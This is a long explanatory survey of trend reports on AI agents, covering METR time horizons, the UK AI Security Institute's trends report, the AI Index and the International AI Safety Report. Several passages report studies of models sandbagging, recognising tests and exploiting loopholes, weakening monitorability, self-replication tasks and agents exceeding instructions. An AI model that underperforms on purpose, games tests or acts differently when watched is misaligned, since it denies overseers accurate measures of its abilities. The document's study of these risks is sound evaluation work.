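# Annual trend reports on AI agents: what they show about capability and failure, and how far they can forecast coding agents

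## What a trend report on AI agents measures

A trend report on AI agents is a publication that repeats a measurement of what agents can do or how they fail, so readers can compare periods. Governments, universities, non-profit testing groups and companies publish them. Some come out once a year, like the AI Index, a compilation from Stanford University. Others are web pages that their owners update whenever they have a new figure.

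An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text. The agent issues a command, receives the result as input and issues the next command, until the task is done or the attempt runs out of time or money. Without tools, the same model would answer a question and stop.

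Publishers define agents slightly differently. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, defines them as systems that complete multi-step actions on a user's behalf. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines them as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. These are mostly the same systems. But a programming tool that asks its user to approve every change is an agent under the first definition and a doubtful case under the second, so two publishers counting agents in use could count different sets of systems.

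A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output to the model. Some scaffolds also split a large job into smaller ones. The same model can pass a task with one scaffold and fail it with another, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

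Coding agents write and change software. To fix a bug, a coding agent might search the project for the relevant files, edit them, run the project's tests, edit again, and submit a pull request, which is a proposed change that the people in charge of the project accept or reject. Software is convenient to measure because an automatic test can often show whether a program works, though not whether anyone would want to maintain it.

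### Capability, failure and reliability

Capability is what an agent is able to do. Testers usually express it as average success over a set of tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from the non-profit testing group METR, expresses it as the time a human expert needs to complete tasks at which the agent should succeed with a stated probability, such as 50%.

A failure mode is a recurring way of failing. An agent may act without reading the data available to it, or go beyond its instructions, such as by deleting files when the user asked only for a list of them. Researchers at Princeton University, who test agents on customer service among other things, treat incorrect charges and refunds as a separate failure mode. The choice of categories isn't obvious. An agent can finish the task but break a rule along the way, and the scoring method determines whether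 that attempt counts as a success, a failure or both.

Reliability is separate from capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and divides it into four parts. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task under identical conditions. Robustness is whether it copes with a tool that times out, a reordered data file or a rephrased instruction. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often it breaks set rules and how bad the consequences are. A weak agent can do well on all four within the tasks it can handle.

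Two hypothetical agents illustrate the difference. Both succeed on 80% of their attempts over 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance on every task, and each attempt is independent of the others. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^5 is the chance that all five do. For Agent A, both figures are 80%. For Agent B, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, while pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

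Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. Agent A gets the maximum score of 1 and Agent B gets 0.36. A report that gave only average success would make the two agents look identical. Agent B is the better choice for someone who can check results easily, since a few tries will nearly always produce a solution. A company that lets the agent run unattended would probably prefer Agent A and keep it away from the 20 tasks it fails.

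### Editions, trackers and the reasons for publishing them

A dated edition of a trend report has fixed contents. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* draws on evidence published before December 2025, and it states that its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. METR, by contrast, runs a tracker, which it updates when it has new measurements. A change of method can alter a tracker's old figures as well as its new ones, so anyone who quotes one should give the date and the version.

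The distinction between a snapshot and a series is independent of this one. Eurostat's *Time series* (2021) defines a series as a sequence of data that shows how the value of a variable changes over time, normally collected at regular intervals. A snapshot gives the value once. Two yearly snapshots form a series only if they contain the same quantity, but a single edition can also contain a series. The UK AI Security Institute calls its first edition a snapshot, yet its charts cover several years, with each model placed at its release date. For some of the older models, the institute tested a later version than the one first released. As the institute points out, this would make those models look more capable than they were at release, and progress look slower than it was.

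Publishers' first reason for producing trend reports is to establish a common set of facts. The UK government, in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), promises a shared evidence base for officials, industry and researchers, and wants to cut through hype and misinformation. Publishers also want early warning of risks. Bengio's group describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a policymaker who acts early may entrench a useless rule, and one who waits may leave the public exposed. Regular measurement should shorten the wait for evidence. Researchers at Princeton University recommend a more modest kind of warning, which is to retest the same agents at intervals to catch any that have quietly become worse.

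Independent figures can also help readers check companies' claims, and more detailed figures allow a better check. The UK AI Security Institute leaves out the names of models and companies, so readers can compare its results with general claims across the industry but not with those of a particular company. A company's report on its own product, such as Cognition's review of its coding agent Devin, provides no outside check, though its records may be useful for other purposes.

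The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also includes predictions of future capability, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. The UK institute asks readers not to treat its report as a forecast. Readers extend the trend lines anyway, which means assuming that whatever drove the trend will continue.

### What makes two periods comparable

Official statisticians faced this problem long before AI. In a handbook on presenting data, the OECD attributes differences between figures to differences in definitions, units and classifications, and in how the data are collected and processed. In a test of agents, six things in particular must stay fixed, or the publisher must report the change.

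A trend report's figure depends first on its tasks. METR (2026) warns that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, so a new mix of tasks could change the figure more than a new model would. The number of tasks also affects the uncertainty. To estimate it, the UK AI Security Institute runs each model ten times on each task, calculates a success rate per task, and divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. With the same spread in success rates, 25 tasks give an error bar twice as wide as 100 tasks do, and repeating the same 25 more times would do little to narrow it.

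Small changes to the scaffold are common. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, METR ran most models with one scaffold but modified it slightly for two OpenAI models, o1 and o1-preview. The computing budget is how much computation the agent may use while it works. The UK institute does not set this budget to the maximum, so it says it may underestimate what models can do. If it allowed more computation next year, it would probably report a rise in capability even if the models had not improved.

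Scoring can shift a result in the same way. When the Princeton University researchers restricted a test to tasks they had cleared of grading errors, nearly all scores for safety and predictability rose, though the agents were the same. The choice of models matters too, because many charts draw a line through the best result so far. That line cannot fall, however poor the newer models are. The sixth item is the denominator, the number the publisher divides by, and it causes enough trouble to need its own example below.

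A series break is a change in any of these that means later figures can't be compared with earlier ones. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), part of a standard that statistical agencies use to exchange data, has separate codes for breaks and slight deviations. In a break, the content or method differs from the preceding period, while a slight deviation is too small to count as a break. METR's adjustment for the two OpenAI models looks like a slight deviation, but a new set of tasks is a break.

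The usual remedy is to overlap the old and new methods. SDMX's *Cross Domain Concept Scheme* lets an agency record a value by each method for the period of the break, so that users can see how much of the jump comes from the change of method. METR (2026) did something close to this when it moved to version 1.1 of its time horizons, with new tasks and new testing software. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and found that the new values generally lay within the old margins of error. It left out the others because some were no longer available, some (GPT-2 and GPT-3, for instance) would have needed a heavily altered scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. These reasons are reasonable, but they mean that the early part of the series has been checked less than the late part.

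A series can also stop separating the best models without any change of method, because they all score too high on its test. This is called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a test as saturated when the top models are statistically alike and close to the highest score that the test allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. Their index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. They calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate.

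On an invented test of 100 tasks, the index is 0.87 if the best model scores 96% and the fifth 92%. If they score 60% and 30%, it is about 0.14, and the test still separates models well. But if they score 30% and 26%, the index is even higher, at 0.96, though every model fails most of the tasks. So the index shows when the top models' scores are close together, but can't by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues concede that the two are hard to tell apart, because a test's real ceiling is usually unknown. A flat line in a trend report may therefore mean that agents have stopped improving or that the test can no longer measure their improvement.

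### Count, rate and share

Suppose that every condition above holds and a tester follows one failure mode, exceeding instructions, for two years. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures of any kind | 60 | 200 |
| Failures by exceeding instructions (count) | 12 | 80 |
| Divided by all attempts (failure rate) | 12% | 8% |
| Divided by all failures (failure share) | 20% | 40% |

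Three writers could use the same data to make different but accurate claims about agents exceeding their instructions. One could report that this behaviour now makes up twice as large a share of failures, another that its rate per attempt has fallen by a third, and another that the number of cases has risen almost sevenfold. The share doubled because other failures fell faster, from 48% of attempts to 12%. The number of cases rose because people used the agent ten times as much.

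Someone deciding whether to give the agent a single task needs the rate. A developer choosing which fault to fix next needs the share, and whoever cleans up afterwards needs the count. Readers who confuse these measures can misread a report, most often by taking a rising share to mean a rising danger.

Rabanser and colleagues compute how often an agent breaks the rules across all tasks, but they average the severity of the harm only across the tasks in which it broke them. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. They multiply the violation rate by the average severity, which gives the expected harm per task. If average severity in the invented example rose from 0.5 in year 1 to 0.75 in year 2, the expected harm would be 0.06 in both years (0.12 × 0.5 and 0.08 × 0.75), because violations became rarer but more severe.

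Not every kind of evidence allows all these calculations. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year, but it can only calculate percentages of the people who answer. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, doesn't record how many uses went well.

| Kind of evidence | Denominator | Typical publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly syntheses | None of their own; each figure keeps that of its source | Stanford University |
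| Repeated capability tests | Attempts at a set of tasks | METR |
| Repeated failure tests | All attempts for a rate, failures for a share | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Records of agents in use | Sessions or pull requests in the publisher's logs | Cognition |
| Surveys | People or companies that answered | Stack Overflow |
| Incident reports | Usually none | AI Incident Database |

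## Yearly reports by governments, universities and expert panels

Three yearly reports cover AI agents at some length. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Stanford University's AI Index collects scores from public leaderboards, which rank models by test results. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises published research, and many experts comment on its drafts. Only the UK report consists mainly of new measurements, while the other two depend on what others chose to measure.

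### Where the figures come from

The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 when it published its report on 18 December 2025. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It chose the topics and tasks itself, and they reflect its job of informing governments about security. They cover hacking, chemistry and biology, self-replication, ways around a model's safeguards, and some effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. To prevent misuse, the institute keeps the details of its riskiest tests secret, so outsiders can't rerun them. But companies let it test some models before release, so it sees things that outsiders don't.

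The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), features a selection of agent tests that other groups run. Its scores for OSWorld, in which agents operate an ordinary desktop computer, come from Epoch AI. Its scores for GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling, come from a leaderboard at Princeton University, and those for WebArena, a test of work on websites, come from a shared online spreadsheet.

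The AI Index compiles results from sources that keep changing, which causes small errors. On Vibe Code Bench, where a model has to build a complete web application, the report's text gives the best model 56.5% and GPT-5.2 nearly 47%, while the chart on the same page shows 57.6% and 53.5%. The text and chart probably used different versions of the leaderboard. The editors also rescale some scores. In a chart that compares AI with people, they divide each year's best score by the human score, so 66.3% on OSWorld becomes about 92% of human performance.

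A team of over 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, and ran no tests for it. Specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

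These publications aren't independent of each other. The UK institute supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat, and the report's writers include people from Stanford and Epoch AI, as well as Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who developed the reliability measures described above. If two of the reports describe agents as improving quickly, that may be only because they draw on the same data or the same people.

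The latest editions of the AI Index and the Safety Report are from 2026. The UK institute said it aimed to publish regular editions of its own trends report, but has since published work on single topics instead. For example, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent were weakening. When that paper came out in December 2026, the institute's website still linked to the first edition of the trends report.

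Two other yearly series cover agents. One comes from a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. The panel has 40 members, is co-chaired by Bengio and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, and expects to publish a fuller report in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The other is the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich has published for nine years. Benaich has a stake in the technology, and *The State of AI Report 2026* mentions companies that he has invested in (Benaich, 2026). But he makes predictions each year and later grades them, which few publishers of trend reports do.

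### What the reports found about agents

The UK AI Security Institute found steep rises in everything it tested agents on. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by late 2025 they completed 50% on average. The report's glossary defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years of experience, but its list of milestones puts the level at under one year. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which usually require at least ten years of experience. On software tasks that take a human expert an hour or more, success rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

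The institute also measures autonomy by testing the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. They did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. The tasks are simplified, so a high score doesn't show that a model could copy itself outside the test.

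A separate study by the institute examined what people allow agents to do by classifying over 1,000 publicly listed connectors that link AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. The figures don't show how many people used the connectors or what happened when they did.

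Stanford HAI reports the following results for the best agent on five tests.

| Test | Task | Earlier score | Later score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | about 12% | 66.3% (2025) | 72.35% |
| GAIA | Questions that require browsing and files | about 20% (January 2025) | 74.5% (September 2025) | 92% |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | about 15% (2023) | 74.3% (early 2026) | 78.2% |
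| MLE-bench | Machine learning competitions | about 17% (2024) | 64.4% (early 2026) | none given |
| Cybench | Computer security challenges | 15% (2024) | 93% (early 2026) | none given |

The AI Index's main claim about failure is that agents still fail "roughly one in three attempts" on structured tests. This matches OSWorld, where the best agent failed 33.7% of the time. But the best agent failed only 7% of the time on Cybench and about 26% on GAIA and WebArena, so one in three isn't a general failure rate. These rates are also for the best agent only, and an average agent would fail more often. The human score on OSWorld comes from computer science students, whose median time on a task was about two minutes. An agent close to that score is close to students at short tasks, which are very different from the hour-long software work in the UK tests.

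The AI Index also warns about errors in the tests themselves, and here it seems to misread its source. It reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on one set of mathematics questions to 42% on another, GSM8K. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means that a method picks the 50 most suspicious questions, experts check them, and the score is the share that are bad. On that reading, 42% would mean 21 bad questions among those 50. In a test of 1,000 questions, 21 would be about 2%, plus any that the method missed. All nine tests in the chart consist of questions and answers, so the figures don't measure errors in OSWorld or any other test of agents.

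According to Bengio and colleagues, coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes AI systems completing some software tasks of "multiple hours". These claims can both be true, because the release omits "reliably" and an agent that usually succeeds at half-hour tasks will succeed at some much longer ones. But someone who read only the release would form a much higher estimate of what agents can do.

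The reports also contain evidence that some of the improvement comes from scaffolds. The UK institute spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold and raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model also reached 25% success using about 13% of the tokens it needed with the standard one. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Benaich cites a similar result for coding. Changing a model's tools, context and feedback, but not the model itself, raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing.

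### Why failure gets less space

All three reports give failure less space than capability. Of the 25 charts in the UK institute's report, three show how easily experts could break through models' safeguards, but none shows how often agents ignore instructions in ordinary work or why they fail at tasks. The AI Index's section on agents covers six tests in four pages, and every chart plots success. Measures of factual errors are in another chapter.

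The Safety Report is more balanced. It has 18 pages on present and future capabilities and 13 on malfunctions (five on reliability and eight on loss of control). It also has 26 pages on misuse by people and 50 on risk management.

Effort is probably one reason for the imbalance. An automatic test yields a success rate as soon as the run ends, but to find out why an agent failed, a person or a program has to read the record of what it did. The UK AI Security Institute ran an automated monitor over 2,700 records of past tests to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, but concedes that models could be sandbagging in ways the monitor can't detect. A similar search for every failure mode would be a large project, and researchers would first have to define each mode.

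The institute also has less reason to care about ordinary failures. It wants to know what an attacker could get out of a model, so a failed hacking attempt mostly means that the danger hasn't arrived yet. A company that wants an agent to process invoices would need more emphasis on ordinary failures.

Stanford HAI's yearly report can't compile figures that nobody has published. It describes tests of agents' tool use and of their collaboration with each other and with people as underdeveloped. It also cites research that found developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact to be sparse and declining.

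Data from outside tests are even thinner. Bengio and colleagues write that criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and sexual imagery is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Their finding concerns generated content rather than agents, but data on agents have a similar problem, because incident databases usually don't record total use and so can't be used to calculate how common incidents are.

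Even good failure tests might underestimate how often agents fail. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. They report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test will fail less often there than in use. In dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, a summary of the UN panel's report, the panel also warns that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that cases of violations are accumulating, but gives no rate.

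### How quickly a yearly figure went out of date

The UK AI Security Institute revised a figure in its trends report about three months after estimating it. The report states that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, an estimate from November 2025. In February 2026 the institute estimated 4.7 months. It published the newer figure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, along with results from two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covered the post on 14 May.

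The institute calculates time horizons by METR's method, using an 80% chance of success. It has timed people on just over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The institute fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models over time. If the doubling time is D months, the time horizon after t months is its starting value multiplied by 2^(t/D).

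Over a year, a doubling time of eight months would multiply a 16-minute time horizon by 2.8, to about 45 minutes, while one of 4.7 months would multiply it by 5.9, to about 94 minutes. A government that planned its cyber defences around the published eight-month figure would therefore have expected a time horizon about half as long as the newer estimate implies.

It is harder to tell how much of the change was real acceleration. The chart behind the eight-month figure goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived. Leaving out the slower early period would shorten the doubling time even if nothing had changed since. The trends report also called eight months an upper bound, so it allowed for faster doubling. The newer estimate is fairly stable when any single model is omitted,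 staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

The test also had too few hard tasks for the two new models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and all six once the AI Security Institute removed the token limit. The institute therefore knows that both models beat the trend, but can't say by how much. It keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high for the calculation to work, and because the limit keeps the series comparable. The limit is low, though. In other experiments the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably have kept improving beyond that.

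Another of the trends report's findings went out of date just as quickly. In December 2025 the institute wrote that models struggled with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack in many steps. The range it described had nine stages. Of the first three, models increasingly passed the easiest but seldom passed the other two. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both ranges the institute then used. It completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. These networks were small and had no active defenders, and the agent already had access when it started.

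The public waited longer than the yearly schedule required. The institute had a faster estimate by February but did not publish it for about three months, and during that time the trends report still gave eight months. The institute was evidently measuring often enough, so the delay came from its decisions about when to publish.

### Yearly editions and faster updates

A yearly edition leaves time for checking. The Safety Report's rounds of review would be hard to repeat every month, and fast publication has its own errors. The institute's first post on Mythos Preview was soon outdated because the institute received a newer version of the model, which did better. In May, the institute could not tell whether the two new models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, but someone writing a year later would probably have known.

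Non-specialists such as ministers can also read one yearly report with a glossary more easily than a year's worth of technical posts, each with its own token limits and exclusions.

Policymakers also get a fixed text that they can all cite. The governments behind the Safety Report timed its 2026 edition for a summit in India that February. In September, Daystar University in Kenya hosted a launch of the same edition, which The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered as current news. By then, however, the edition's evidence was at least nine months old. If the length of task that an agent can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would nearly quadruple in nine months.

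Publishers have tried to solve this with updates between editions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. It came out in November 2025, ten months after the first Safety Report and three months before the second. A thematic update like this doesn't refresh the figures on agents, but the UK AI Security Institute's posts do add new measurements. The institute's trends report put the best open models, which anyone can download, four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A later post put the gap for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two hacking figures can be compared with each other, but not with the figure in the trends report, which comes from general tests by other organisations.

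A running tracker seems clearly better than a yearly edition for the doubling time of hacking tasks, because the figure changes too much in a year and one new model is enough for a new measurement. The case for a tracker is weaker for the Safety Report's account of what is known about reliability or loss of control, because that account changes more slowly and its value depends on the review it went through.

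The UK institute publishes a yearly trends report and a series of posts, with little to connect them. Every page of its website links to the report, which still gives the eight-month figure with no sign that the institute has revised it. A dated note beside that figure, with the newer estimate and a link to the post, would solve most of the problem without a new edition.

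## Repeated tests of what agents can do

The best-known repeated test of AI agents is METR's time horizon, which rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because test scores have little clear meaning outside the test. If one agent scores 60% on easy tasks and another scores 40% on hard ones, the scores don't show which agent is better. Measuring task length in hours of human work puts both agents on a common scale.

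### How METR calculates a time horizon

To measure how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no reliable time for a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and a program can score them.

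The agent then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, and each attempt is a pass or a fail. METR looks for passes the agent got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

Next METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Alexander Barry gives the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

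p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. The time horizon for any other chance of success is then:

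time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On the original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. At p = 0.8, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), which gives a β of about 0.58. Multiplying by ln 2 gives a slope of about 0.4 per doubling of task length. Since e^(−0.4) is about two thirds, each doubling cuts the agent's odds of success by about a third. The odds fall from 4 to 1 at 27 minutes to even at 289 minutes, 3.4 doublings later. The curve predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

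The same formula would put the 99% time horizon at about seven seconds, but METR doesn't publish time horizons at that level. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, nearly all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero.

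To get a trend, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots their time horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. For example, with METR's newer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is 5.3 times as long, or 2.4 doublings, so between these two models the time horizon doubled about every 3.7 months.

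A time horizon of five hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The agent has an even chance of success across five-hour tasks as a whole, but its chance varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

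### The series and its revisions

METR's first version, in March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, agents could cheat or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimates for the rest.

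The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts:

| First year of data | Doubling time, original version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR had no new estimates for models from before 2023 and used the old ones for both figures. The growth rates in the last column differ by almost a factor of five, though they all describe the same series. Readers have also made their own estimates. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would be a doubling time of 110 days.

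The new tasks made progress look faster because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which slightly changes what it is estimating. It also says its margins of error make the old and new estimates look more compatible than they are. The margins show how much the results might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the old and new estimates are based on mostly the same tasks.

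METR also checked how its new testing software, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), affected results. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old software and the new. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. The differences were small on the new tasks, where o3 had a time horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes with the new.

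In March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it calculated time horizons. Its software had been penalising steep slopes, so every curve was slightly too shallow. The error raised the 50% time horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and lowered 80% time horizons in general. The correction cut the 50% figures for recent models by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. The doubling times in the table date from before the correction, and correcting them would probably make the most recent one a little longer.

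By then the series was close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 as "nearly saturated" within weeks of that version's release. METR needs both tasks that an agent mostly fails and tasks that it mostly passes to place the 50% point of a curve, but no task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added no more models over the summer. In June it separately published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, but considered none of them robust.

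### How precise the time horizons are

METR gives wide margins of error, but people who share its chart often leave them out. The original estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Version 1.1 narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours. METR's note on limitations says its author has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

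Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Barry recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon using only the tasks that METR keeps private, and it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from four machine learning tasks whose solutions are public, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also strong on similar tasks elsewhere. Barry therefore suspects that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect a time horizon estimate.

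Time horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a very short task, but agents sometimes do. These failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% time horizon and lowers the 80% one. Barry tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% time horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

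Barry then tried about a dozen other ways to fit the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% one by up to 100%. A version that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on tasks that weren't used to fit it. This suggests that METR has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model, which makes the 80% figures less reliable than the 50% ones. Because two numbers determine the whole curve, better results on the hardest tasks can even lower a model's 80% time horizon.

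Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to have overestimated times, which probably exaggerates the time horizons of the best models. His rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but he thinks the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

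Outside critics have focused on METR's tasks and the people it timed. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons of between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

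METR's staff concede much of this. They have said since the original paper that their tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and they acknowledge that most tasks have few human timings or none. They also think they overestimate how long tasks take, because the people they time are as new to the project as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew it would be faster. They argue that these errors affect the level of the time horizons more than the trend. They point out that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, and that if every human time were 50% too long, every time horizon would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same.

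That defence works well for the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months, which the note on limitations still supports. It is weaker for the claim that progress sped up in 2025. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, points out that few of the longest tasks have been timed with people, so an error in the estimated times for those tasks alone would change the slope of the recent part of the trend line.

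METR's method also works better on some kinds of task than others. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although higher-paid jobs should take longer. METR's note leaves this lack of correlation unexplained.

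### Whether progress has accelerated

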